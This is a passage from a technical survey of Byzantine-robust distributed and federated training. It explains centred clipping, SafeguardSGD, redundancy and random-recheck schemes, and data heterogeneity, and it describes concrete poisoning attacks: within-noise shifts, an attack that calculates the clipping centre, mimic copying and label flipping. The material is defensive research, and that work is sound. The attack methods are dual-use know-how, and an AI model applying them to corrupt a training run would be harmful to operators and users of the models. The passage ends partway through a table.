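The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. Written out in full, the average is

mᵢ = (1 − β)·(latest gradient + β × the one before + β² × the one before that + …).

The weights add up to almost 1 once training has run for a while, so a shift of zσ in every gradient is still a shift of zσ in the average. Independent noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls to σ·√((1 − β)/(1 + β)). For z = 0.3 this gives:

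| β | Noise in an honest message | Shift relative to that noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 4.2 |

With β = 0.99, the average is as precise as a plain average over 199 rounds. A shift of 0.3σ is then far outside the honest group in a single round, so a rule that discards distant messages can reject it.

An attacker can still stay 0.3 standard deviations from the honest mean by reducing its shift from 0.3σ to about 0.02σ. Momentum therefore limits the size of the shift an attacker can hide, but doesn't identify the attacker. In the theory of Karimireddy and colleagues, β moves closer to 1 as the planned training run gets longer, so the largest shift an attacker can hide shrinks towards zero and the error floor disappears.

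Momentum on the server doesn't have this effect. The server's outputs already contain the attackers' shift, and averaging them over time preserves it. The lower bound also still applies, because the server doesn't keep a separate history for each worker.

The running average includes outdated gradients, computed at the model's earlier parameters, so more momentum is not always better, as the section on measuring damage explains.

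Newer methods still build on the idea. Li and colleagues apply the running average twice, which roughly halves the variance again when the average spans many rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines robust aggregation of worker momentum with Muon, a recent method for training neural networks.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with their own rule, centred clipping. It starts from a centre v, normally the server's output in the previous round, and has a radius τ:

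1. For each message mᵢ, the server computes the difference mᵢ − v.
2. If the difference is longer than τ, the server shortens it to length τ without changing its direction.
3. The server averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

As a formula,

output = v + (1/n) × sum of (mᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

One message can move the output by at most τ/n, whatever its size, and all the attackers together can move it by at most δτ. The rule doesn't discard any messages, so honest workers with unusual messages still have some influence.

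In the seven-worker example from earlier, the honest workers send 0.8 to 1.2 and two attackers both send x. Suppose the previous output was 1.0 and τ = 0.2. For x = 0.95, centred clipping clips no messages and outputs 0.986, the same as the plain average. For both x = 0.7 and x = −10, it outputs 0.943. The median gives 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, so centred clipping is more accurate in all three cases.

This assumed an accurate centre, but the attackers also influence the output that becomes the next centre. If the same messages arrive again with x = −10, the output falls from 0.943 to 0.918, and over further rounds it settles at 0.9, no better than the median. The cap applies to each round separately, so small shifts in the same direction can still add up. The server also corrects a very inaccurate centre slowly. If v were 0, it would clip all seven differences and the output would rise only to 0.086.

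A smaller radius τ limits attackers' influence but distorts honest messages more. In the proof, τ is of order ρ/√δ, where ρ is the typical distance between two honest messages. Attackers can then move the output by about δτ = √δ·ρ, which is of the same order as the unavoidable error described earlier. Worker momentum reduces ρ, so the server can use a smaller radius.

The proven guarantee covers at most 10 per cent attackers and limits the squared error to 4,000·δρ² once the server has repeated the clipping often enough. For δ = 0.1 that is 400ρ², which is too large to be useful in practice, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constant small. The lower bound also applies to clipping without worker momentum, because the server keeps only its own last output from one round to the next.

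### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination in 2021 by training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. They compared centred clipping with Krum, the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, each with β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99. According to the main text, 11 workers were Byzantine in the reversed-gradient attack, which used ε = 0.1, and five were Byzantine in the other attacks. In those, the Byzantine workers used the within-noise shift, reversed the signs of their own gradients, or trained on wrong labels.

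Without momentum, all the rules, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the within-noise shift. Momentum generally improved all of them. Centred clipping was the best rule in almost every test, and its accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers.

The strength of the within-noise attack in these tests is unclear. The paper's appendix gives 11 attackers for every attack and a shift of z ≈ 1.06. That matches the formula from the section on hidden shifts for 11 attackers, but for five attackers the formula gives only 0.25.

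Özfatura and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with five attackers and reported exact accuracies:

| Rule and attack | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, within-noise shift | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centred clipping, reversed gradient with ε = 0.2 | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Trimmed mean, within-noise shift | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Geometric median, within-noise shift | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |

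The attackers in the first column shifted each parameter by only 0.25 standard deviations, according to the cited formula. With five attackers out of 25, that would move a plain average by 0.05 standard deviations. Centred clipping reached 87 per cent in a run with one attacker, for which the formula gives no shift, so the small, steady shift lowered its result by about 50 percentage points.

Momentum recovered nearly all of that loss, but it protected less well as the number of attackers grew, partly because the formula then allows a larger shift. With β = 0.99 and centred clipping, accuracy under the within-noise shift fell to 56.7 per cent with ten attackers and 40.0 per cent with 12. If the 2021 tests did have 11 attackers, their results were considerably better than these.

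### An attack aimed at the centre

Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping gives a false sense of security because earlier attacks placed their messages near the current honest mean, while the server measures distance from its previous output. The clipping therefore shortened many false messages that were close to the honest ones.

The server's centre is its previous output, and the change between two successive models is that output multiplied by the learning rate. A worker that knows or guesses the learning rate can therefore calculate the centre. The new attack places the false message close enough to the centre that the server doesn't clip it, and shifts it in a direction roughly perpendicular to the server's last step. Clipping depends only on distance from the centre, so the server treats this message like any other at the same distance.

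Momentum helps this attack in one respect, by making the server's steps change direction more slowly, which keeps the perpendicular pushes aligned from round to round. Each accepted push also moves the centre for the next round. A check on direction would not easily have caught the attack either. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the false messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 to the previous output, compared with 0.04 for the honest average.

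The radius of 1 is equivalent to the default that Karimireddy and colleagues used at this level of momentum. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attackers out of 25 | Within-noise shift | Attack aimed at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 65.9% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 48.9% |
| 8 | 75.2% | 40.3% |
| 12 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

With five attackers, the new attack lowered centred clipping's accuracy by about 36 percentage points more than the within-noise shift did. Under the new attack, the trimmed mean kept 65.9 per cent accuracy and the geometric median kept 52.6 per cent, so centred clipping went from the best of the three rules to the worst. The damage varied by task. On CIFAR-100, centred clipping's accuracy was 19.2 per cent under the new attack and 59.0 per cent under the within-noise shift. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 83.8 and 90.7 per cent.

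### Making the centre harder to predict

Özfatura and colleagues also propose a repair, sequential centred clipping, in which the centre moves several times within a round:

1. The server sorts the workers by how closely the direction of their messages matches the current centre, and divides the sorted list into clusters.
2. It forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster.
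3. It averages the first group's messages, clips the average around the centre, and uses the result as the new centre.
4. It repeats step 3 with each remaining group, and the last centre is the round's output.

Attackers can't predict the later centres because they depend on the random groups. Attackers who send similar messages also tend to be in the same cluster, so few of them end up in the same group. In tests on CIFAR-10 with five attackers and β = 0.9, training with the new rule was nearly as accurate as training without attackers.

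The method is weaker when the attackers' messages are spread over several clusters, as can happen with the within-noise shift. Several attackers may then be in the same group, and Özfatura and colleagues recommend worker momentum to make this less likely. They also call the repair completely robust against their attack, which is too strong, because they designed the attack for a fixed centre and did not redesign it for the new rule. The first group in each round also still uses a centre that attackers can calculate.

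### When attackers change places

All these uses of history assume that a worker's past behavior helps predict its present behavior. Dorfman and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails. A software update can introduce or remove a fault, volunteers join and leave, and an attacker may behave honestly for a time to avoid detection.

A long memory can do harm after a faulty worker is repaired. If the fault corrupted the worker's running average and β = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the old error is still in its messages 100 rounds after the repair, although the worker is now honest.

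Dorfman and colleagues therefore designed a method with a much shorter memory. Each round, the server draws a random whole number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. The workers send gradients from batches of 1, 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ examples, and the server applies a robust rule to each batch size separately. It then combines the three results:

output = result for 1 + 2ᴶ × (result for 2ᴶ − result for 2ᴶ⁻¹).

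The server leaves out the second term when 2ᴶ exceeds the number of rounds T. The factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets how rarely each J occurs, so the differences add up on average to the result for the largest batch, which has about T examples. The output therefore has almost as little hidden bias as if every worker had used that batch in every round, while the average number of examples each worker processes per round grows only like log T. An extra filter protects against attackers who switch in the middle of a large batch.

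If the set of attackers changes in no more than about √T of T rounds (roughly 100 of 10,000), the method converges almost as fast as the best methods do with fixed attackers. With more changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number. The proof assumes that gradient noise has a fixed maximum size, which is stricter than the limit on variance that Karimireddy and colleagues use.

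## Finding attackers by their record or by recomputing their work

Worker momentum limits how large a hidden shift can be, but it doesn't remove the attacker from training. A server that keeps a record of each worker's messages can exclude the attacker. SafeguardSGD, the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, does this by adding up each worker's gradients and comparing the totals.

### The steps of SafeguardSGD

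The server keeps two totals for each worker, one over a short window of T₀ rounds and one over a long window of T₁ rounds. Each total restarts from zero when its window ends. Every round has four steps:

1. The server adds each worker's new gradient to that worker's two totals.
2. For each window, it finds a central worker, meaning one whose total lies within a distance θ of the totals of more than half of all n workers.
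3. It excludes every worker whose total, in either window, is more than 2θ from the central worker's.
4. It averages the latest gradients of the remaining workers and takes a step.

The distance between honest totals grows like √T, so θ does too. In the theory, θ is large enough that any two honest totals almost certainly lie within θ of each other. The honest workers are safe even if the central worker is an attacker. Attackers are in the minority, so at least one honest total lies within θ of the central one. All other honest totals lie within θ of that honest total, and therefore within 2θ of the centre.

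An attacker can avoid exclusion only by keeping its total within 2θ of the centre. Its accumulated shift can then grow no faster than √T, and the proof shows such a shift does little harm to convergence. The proof assumes that gradient noise has a fixed maximum size.

The experiments used ten workers, four of them attackers, and the server calculated the exclusion limit from the workers' messages. For each worker, it measured the distance from that worker's total to the fifth-nearest other total. The worker with the smallest distance, S, became the centre, and the server excluded any worker whose total was further from the centre's than the larger of 1.5 times S and 7.5. (The paper prints this rule once with a maximum and once with a minimum, but only the maximum makes sense, because the minimum would soon exclude honest workers too.) An honest worker's five nearest neighbours can all be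 honest, whereas an attacker has only three accomplices, so its distance is small only if at least two honest workers are close to it.

### A steady shift after 100 rounds

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with batches of ten images per worker. Training lasted 140 epochs (passes through the training images) of 500 rounds each. The short window was one epoch and the long window was six. A simpler version used a single window of three epochs.

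In the within-noise attack, the four attackers shifted every parameter by 0.3σ, slightly less than the 0.43σ that the corrected formula would allow. Over 100 rounds, this shift adds up to 30σ per parameter, while honest noise adds up to about 10σ. The totals of two honest workers then typically differ by √(100 + 100)·σ ≈ 14σ. An attacker's total has no noise of its own, so it typically differs from an honest one by √(900 + 100)·σ ≈ 32σ.

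The false totals should therefore be about 2.2 times as far from the honest ones as the honest ones are from each other. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured distances of 5.3 to 6.3 between honest workers and at least 12.5 between honest workers and attackers, a ratio of at least 2.0 to 2.4. The calculation agrees well with these measurements, considering that it assumes constant noise and a perfectly steady shift.

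SafeguardSGD detected all four attackers within 150 rounds and reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as training on the honest workers alone. The median, the geometric median and Krum all ended with accuracy between 21 and 23 per cent. Results were similar with 50 workers, 24 of them attackers, and a shift of about 1.5σ.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest steady shift that each window can detect. After T rounds, the ratio of distances is √((1 + z²T)/2), which exceeds 1.5 once z²T is above 3.5.

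| Window | Rounds | Smallest shift it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 500 | 0.08σ |
| 3 epochs | 1,500 | 0.05σ |
| 6 epochs | 3,000 | 0.03σ |

Four attackers who stay just below 0.03σ can remain in training indefinitely, but they move the average of ten workers by only about 0.014σ per round.

### Reversed gradients at 0.6 and 0.7

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. Each attacker sends its gradient multiplied by −ε, with ε small enough to keep its total near the limit. The table gives the number of attackers SafeguardSGD caught in each of three runs with different learning rates, and the best accuracy from those runs.

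| ε | Version | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Caught, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | | | 91.7% | | 68.0% |
| 0.6 | One window | 0, 0, 0 | 89.0% | 0, 0, 0 | 59.9% |
| 0.6 | Two windows | 0, 0, 0 | 89.3% | 0, 0, 0 | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | One window | 1, 2, 3 | 91.2% | 1, 0, 0 | 59.8% |
| 0.7 | Two windows | 1, 2, 4 | 92.1% | 2, 2, 2 | 64.9% |
| 1 | Two windows | all | 92.1% | all | 68.1% |

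The stronger attacks did less harm because the server excluded some of the attackers. If nobody is caught, the average of the ten messages is (6 − 4 × 0.6)/10 = 0.36 times the honest mean for ε = 0.6, and 0.32 times for ε = 0.7. If the server excludes one attacker at ε = 0.7, the average of the remaining nine messages rises to 0.43 times the honest mean, which is better than the 0.36 under the weaker attack. If it excludes two, the average rises to 0.58 times.

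A higher learning rate can make up for short steps, but it also magnifies the noise. If the noise in each worker's gradient is independent, the average under ε = 0.6 has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the average of 1.7 honest workers. The equivalent number is three when two of the attackers are excluded at ε = 0.7, and six when all of them are excluded. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose in the same order, from 60.0 to 64.9 and then 68 per cent. A plain average under fully reversed gradients is equivalent to 0.4 of an honest worker, and it reached 38.3 per cent.

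A similar estimate shows why detection starts near ε = 0.7. Over the window, the reversal grows in proportion to the summed true gradient, while the noise grows more slowly. To be 1.5 times as far from the honest totals as they are from each other, an attacker's total needs a summed gradient about 1.1 times as long as the summed noise at ε = 0.6, 1.0 times at ε = 0.7 and 0.8 times at ε = 1. These ratios are close, so a modest difference between runs can decide whether the server catches any attackers at ε = 0.7.

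SafeguardSGD caught no attackers in two other tests, one where they trained on wrong labels and one where they sent gradients that were 1,000 rounds old. In both, it still matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on honest workers alone.

The rival rules did badly in most of these tests, partly because the conditions didn't suit them. Batches of ten images produce noisy gradients, and Krum and this version of the geometric median each output a single worker's message, so neither averages out the noise. Under fully reversed gradients, Krum reached 57.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the geometric median 59.7 per cent, while a plain average of all ten messages reached 81.4 per cent. Four attackers out of ten is also more than Krum's proof permits, but even with three, Krum reached only 70.9 per cent.

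### Bursts and resets

An attacker can also concentrate its deviation in a short part of training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used this idea to defeat a filter that Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li had published in 2018, which summed each worker's gradients over the whole of training. Over 70,000 rounds, an honest worker's total drifts by about √70,000·σ ≈ 265σ per parameter. An attacker that spreads the same drift evenly over training can shift its gradient by only 0.004σ per round. If it behaves honestly except during five epochs, or 2,500 rounds, it can shift its gradient by about 0.1σ in each of those rounds.

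In the attack, four of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −5 for up to five consecutive epochs. The average gradient was then (6 − 4 × 5)/10 = −1.4 times the honest mean, so the model moved in the wrong direction faster than it had been learning. The filter didn't catch the attackers. When the burst began in the first 75 epochs, the parameters grew too large within one epoch for the computer to represent. When it began after epoch 120, accuracy dropped to 11 per cent within two epochs and never recovered above 40 per cent. The 2018 filter's weakness is its long memory rather than the shape of the loss, although its guarantees cover only convex problems and training a neural network is not convex.

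A burst is easier to detect over a short window because less noise accumulates. Over 500 rounds, an honest total drifts by only about 22σ. Gradients multiplied by −5 also contain five times the normal noise, which alone puts their total about 3.6 times as far from honest totals as honest totals are from each other. The short window probably also explains why SafeguardSGD caught more attackers at ε = 0.7 with two windows than with one.

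Permanent exclusion would keep out a worker that had only a temporary fault. SafeguardSGD can therefore readmit all workers at the end of each long window and start again. The proof still holds because it only requires attackers to keep their identities within a window, so honest and dishonest workers could even swap identities every six epochs. Readmission also lets attackers back in, but if the server needs up to 150 rounds to catch them again, they are active for at most 5 per cent of a 3,000-round window. In the test with the within-noise shift, accuracy remained good despite the resets.

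### Giving several workers the same task

SafeguardSGD can't catch an attacker whose total stays within the spread of honest workers' totals. That spread exists because workers use different batches. If two workers compute the gradient of the same batch at the same parameters, they should get the same answer, so a change of 0.001σ is as easy to detect as one of 1,000σ.

DRACO, which a reviewer of the within-noise attack had pointed to, relies on this. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, explain that DRACO gives every task to at least 2f + 1 workers. Even if all f attackers work on the same task, the honest answers are in the majority and the server recovers the exact gradient. No method can guarantee exact recovery with fewer copies. With four attackers, each task needs nine copies, so ten workers together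 get through little more than one worker could without the copying.

Aspis, a method from Konstantinidis and colleagues, needs fewer copies because it looks for the attackers. The server creates one task for every possible group of r workers, so each pair of workers shares some tasks. The server then compares each pair's answers on those tasks. An honest worker can disagree only with attackers, so a worker that disagrees with more than f others must be an attacker.

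Attackers who collude can still give the same false answer to tasks that no honest worker shares. For ten workers, four of them attackers, the number of such tasks falls quickly as r rises:

| Copies of each task, r | Useful share of the computation | Tasks that only attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0 |

Attackers can do better by choosing whom to contradict. Suppose that workers A, B, C and D are honest, that X, Y and Z are attackers, and that each set of three workers shares one task, which makes 35 tasks. The attackers answer correctly on every task that includes D and falsely on the rest. The server then finds two groups of three that contradict each other, while D agrees with everybody. This reveals an attack but not which group is responsible. The attackers' false answers still win the majority vote on ten of the 35 tasks,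 which are the one they hold alone and the nine that two of them share with A, B or C.

Attackers who do not collude cannot use this trick, and Aspis detects all of them. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that, under the strongest kind of attack, Aspis reduces the share of false gradients by 16 to 99 per cent compared with earlier redundancy-based methods.

The number of tasks is a practical obstacle. With three copies of each task, 15 workers need 455 tasks per round and 50 workers need 19,600, and every task requires at least one training example. A second version, Aspis+, uses far fewer groups. With seven workers it needs seven tasks, and each pair of workers shares exactly one. The server reshuffles the groups every round, so an attacker is soon grouped with honest workers whose results contradict its own. In the experiments, Aspis+ found all attackers within about five rounds, but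 the attackers were chosen at random and had limited ability to collude.

### Random rechecks

The server can save most of this computation by checking only a few gradients, as long as workers can't predict which. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built a system on this principle that needs no trusted server. It works as follows:

1. A public random number determines each worker's batch.
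2. Before exchanging gradients, each worker publishes a hash of its own, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the gradient changes.
3. The workers combine the gradients using centred clipping.
4. The workers then jointly generate a new random number, which selects k validators and a worker for each to check. A validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
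5. If the result doesn't match the published hash, the validator accuses the worker. Everybody else recomputes the gradient, and they ban either the worker or, if the accusation is false, the validator.

If k of the n workers are validators, the useful share of the computation is (n − k)/n. With two validators among 16 workers, this is 7/8, compared with 1/3 for a system that computes every gradient three times.

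The probability of detection doesn't depend on the size of the attack, so a shift within the noise is as likely to be caught as a gradient multiplied by −1,000. Suppose seven of 16 workers are attackers and there is one validator per round. The validator is honest with probability 9/16 and checks a particular attacker with probability 1/15, so the attacker's chance of being caught in one round is 3.75 per cent. Its chance of remaining uncaught is 68 per cent after ten false messages, 15 per cent after 50 and 2 per cent after 100. An attacker can reduce its risk only by attacking less often.

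This gives an attacker no reason to keep its messages small, and a very large one could ruin the model long before the attacker is checked. *SENTINEL* objects to random sampling because some attacks do their damage within a few rounds. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore use clipping to limit the harm in each round and checks to limit the number of rounds in which an attacker can do harm.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* tested attacks of widely different sizes while training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. Seven of the workers were attackers, who behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds and then all attacked at once. For the large attacks, they sent their own gradient multiplied by −1,000 or a similarly large vector in a random direction. For the smaller ones, they sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6, or the within-noise shift.

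The system usually banned all seven attackers within 150 rounds. The calculation above suggests an average of about 37 rounds with one validator, since each ban leaves fewer workers to check and a larger honest share among them. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except the within-noise shift, which required two validators. Weak clipping, with a radius ten times as large, left the model more vulnerable to the huge messages. The size of the attack therefore determined how much damage it did before the ban, but not when the ban came.

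Attackers who attacked only once every ten rounds stayed about ten times longer but did less damage at any one time. One validator was enough against every attack. The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, with seven attackers among 16 machines and then with 31 among 64. The model recovered each time, but these runs omitted the within-noise shift and the scaled reversal, because attackers would have needed to exchange extra messages in every round to coordinate those attacks.

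A banned attacker may try to return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore require newcomers to compute gradients that don't count until a fixed number, say ten, have passed random checks. One false or missing gradient ends the attempt. An attacker that divides one machine equally between two identities can compute a correct gradient for each only half the time, so each identity passes ten checks with probability 1/1,024. The attacker does better to run one identity honestly. With two validators and seven attackers among 16 workers, it must then do about 140 rounds of useful work before it can attack again. The scheme requires attackers to have less than half of the total computing power, by a small margin, because they can approve each other's gradients without checking them.

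### Private data, rounding and proofs

A validator can recompute a worker's gradient only if it has the same data. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that every worker can access the whole training set, and in Aspis the server holds it. Hospitals or phone users who join a federated system to keep their data private can't take part in such checks.

Rounding causes a different problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Different graphics processors, or different versions of the same software, may add the terms of a gradient in different orders. Two honest workers can then compute gradients that differ in the last digits. Any difference changes the hash, so a rule requiring identical hashes would ban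 one of them.

Operators can avoid this by requiring identical hardware and software or by fixing the order of every operation, which tends to be slower. They could also compare the gradients themselves and allow small differences. An attacker could then hide within the tolerance but would gain very little. If the tolerance were 0.001σ, a steady shift of that size would take a million rounds to equal the accumulated noise of one honest worker.

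Cryptography could in principle remove the need to recompute work. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use such proofs to check the server, which must prove that it compared the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates, excluded those whose similarity fell below a threshold and averaged the rest correctly. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested, and accuracy under attack fell by less than 4 per cent on average.

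These proofs don't show that a worker computed its gradient honestly, so a false update that passes the filter enters the average with a valid proof. But they do make it harder for attackers to choose the size of an attack. The public record hides which updates the server excluded and how many, so attackers get no direct feedback to help them find the largest update the filter accepts.

### Checks in open training runs

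Operators of large training runs over the internet use checks that need less compute than full recomputation. Lidin and colleagues describe two additions that make the validator's loss tests in Covenant-72B more reliable. The validator can't test every participant in every round, so it keeps a ranking that carries over between rounds, which reduces the effect of luck in individual tests. It also compares how much a participant's submission lowers the loss on its assigned data and on other data. A participant whose submission helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it has probably copied somebody else's work or skipped its own.

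On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and 16.9 contributed to the model. The system accepted at most 20 contributions per round, kept some participants in reserve, and rejected submissions that were late or of poor quality, so the difference is not a count of attackers.

Scoring by loss can fail if the test is too small. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested Zeno, an earlier method that scores each gradient by its effect on the loss for ten images. When attackers sent fully reversed gradients, the trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.4 per cent, because ten images were too few to show whether a gradient pointed the right way. Zeno even selected gradients that were 1,000 rounds old slightly more often than fresh ones. A submission in Covenant-72B covers 30 training steps on about 12 million tokens, so its effect on the loss should be much easier to measure. But a submission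 that an attacker has weakened only slightly would still lower the loss, and could be hard to distinguish from honest work on less helpful data.

The *Agora* system checks the participants' software more than their results. In its 40-day public run, 330 contributed machines helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The operator kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. Contributors also didn't compute the parameter averages, so none of them could falsify an average directly. But the system combined their parameters in an ordinary weighted average, which doesn't protect against false parameters if somebody defeats the software check.

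Neither paper reports a test with planted attackers who send false messages of different sizes, so the two runs do not show how small an attack their checks would catch.

SENTINEL does report such tests, with more than 75 attack set-ups, on the signals that pass between machines holding different layers of a language model. Trusted machines between the layers compare each signal with a running average of past signals. Without the running average, the method flagged so many honest workers that only 23 per cent of its accusations were correct.

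Most strong attacks led to a ban within about seven rounds, and the model's final loss stayed close to the 3.82 of a run without attackers. The highest final losses came from weaker attacks on the gradients. The method never caught attackers who reversed the sign of 1 per cent of the gradient entries, and the loss ended at 3.99. That increase of 0.17 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 16 per cent lower on average, though the researchers describe the effect of undetected attacks as negligible. The method caught 75 to 79 per cent of attackers who added noise within the normal range, but it took 100 to 230 rounds to do so, and the loss ended at 3.94 to 3.97.

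## How differences between workers' data hide attacks

Most results so far assume that honest workers draw on the same kind of data, so their gradients differ only because of random batches. When workers keep their own data, as hospitals and phones do, that data usually differs from worker to worker, which researchers call data heterogeneity. A hospital that treats mostly children computes a different gradient from one that treats mostly elderly patients, and larger batches do not remove the difference.

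The usual way to measure it is with a bound. Let ∇fᵢ be the gradient that worker i would compute on all its data, without noise, and let ∇f be the average of these over the honest workers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assume that for any parameters,

average over honest workers of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ ζ².

If σ is the length of the noise in a whole gradient and ζ is the length of the differences caused by workers' data, an honest message typically lies about √(σ² + ζ²) from the honest mean. Attackers can hide anywhere within this spread. For the Min-Max attack, the scale ε is roughly the spread divided by the length of the honest mean, minus 1. If ζ is zero and the noise is as long as the honest mean, ε is about zero. If ζ is instead three times as long as the honest mean, the spread grows to √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 times the length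 of the honest mean, and ε rises to about 2.2. These estimates are rough and assume that the differences between workers point in unrelated directions.

Worker momentum reduces σ but not ζ, because a worker's unusual data has much the same effect in every round. With σ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, momentum cannot bring the spread below 0.5. The spread is 1.12 without momentum, 0.55 with β = 0.9 and just over 0.5 with β = 0.99.

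### An error floor that no record can remove

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for any training method, some problems leave a gradient whose squared length is at least δζ²/4. Suppose ten workers train a model with a single parameter x, and at most one of them is Byzantine.

- In the first problem, everybody is honest. Worker 1 has unusual data and sends x − 10, while the other nine send x. The average gradient is x − 1, so the loss is lowest at x = 1.
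- In the second problem, worker 1 is Byzantine and only pretends to have such data. The nine honest workers send x, so the loss is lowest at x = 0.

The server receives the same messages in both problems. Its best compromise is x = 0.5, where the gradient in each problem has length 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. In the first problem, the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean is 9, so the formula gives 0.1 × 9/4 ≈ 0.23.

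This example has no noise, so bigger batches and longer training change nothing. Keeping a record of each worker helped in the earlier example with rare values, but it doesn't help here, because worker 1 sends the same unusual gradient in every round, whether it is honest or not. So a method such as SafeguardSGD could well exclude an honest worker.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) shows how close a server can get to this floor. If workers compute gradients on all their data, a rule with robustness coefficient κ leaves a squared gradient of at most 4κζ², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. With random batches and worker momentum, the lasting part of the bound is 36κζ², and the noise from the batches affects only the terms that shrink.

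Heterogeneity can also lower how many attackers any method can tolerate. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser bound, ζ² + B²‖∇f‖², which lets the differences grow with the gradient. Under this bound, no method can guarantee a limited error once the Byzantine fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one eleventh for B = 3.

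The floor exists because workers with different data compute conflicting gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues show that it disappears if the model is large enough to fit every worker's data, because the honest gradients then become more alike as training approaches the minimum. Their proof requires B² to be less than 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the rule's guarantee. For c = 1 and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, B² must be below 1/6, so the honest gradients must already be fairly similar. But they found that B² fell as they enlarged their network.

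### Honest workers that look like attackers

Robust rules are designed to find a typical message, but there may not be one when workers' data differ greatly. If half of the workers send −1 and half send 1, the mean is about zero, but a median or Krum outputs a value close to −1 or 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST without any attackers. They made some digits up to 500 times as common as others, sorted the images by digit and divided them among the workers in order. The plain average reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the median 80.4. The models trained with the last three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. When each worker had a random mixture of the same images, every rule reached at least 97.7 per cent.

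### Copying an honest worker

The mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, exploits this weakness. All the attackers send copies of one honest worker's message. Each copy is no larger than an honest message, but together they give that worker's data far too much weight.

Suppose six honest workers send −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, and one attacker copies a worker that sent 1. The mean of the honest messages is 0. The median of all seven messages is 1, and Krum also selects 1, because that value has the most identical neighbours. The plain average of all seven is only 0.14.

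The attackers watch the honest workers' messages for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which those messages vary most. They then copy the worker whose messages lie furthest along that direction. In a test on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the images again sorted by digit, Krum reached 37.3 per cent accuracy, the median 64.3 per cent and the plain average 92.7 per cent. When all workers had similar data, every rule stayed above 90 per cent.

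Even if a server detected the identical messages, it could not tell which worker sent the original. Covenant-72B can penalise copying because its validator can identify the data each participant should have used, but a server that cannot see the workers' data cannot check for copying this way.

The damage from a mimic attack depends on which honest message the attackers copy. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), they copy the outlier that has the most other honest messages around it. Mimic often did the most damage of the five attacks tested, both against robust rules alone and against rules combined with the two mixing methods described below.

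### Wrong labels and the plain average

In label flipping, a worker follows the training procedure but uses false labels. On MNIST, the usual version relabels each digit y as 9 − y. The worker still computes its message from data, which limits how much the message can differ from those of honest workers.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, work out what follows from this limit for a simple linear classifier. They prove that if each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, the greatest distance between a mislabelled worker's gradient and the honest average is of the same order as the greatest such distance for an honest worker. Wrong labels then do not make a gradient much more unusual than the honest ones.

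The plain average leaves a squared gradient of order δ²A², while the robust rules' bounds depend on ξ. If A and ξ are equal, the bounds are as follows, in multiples of ξ² and ignoring constants:

| Rule | Bound | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
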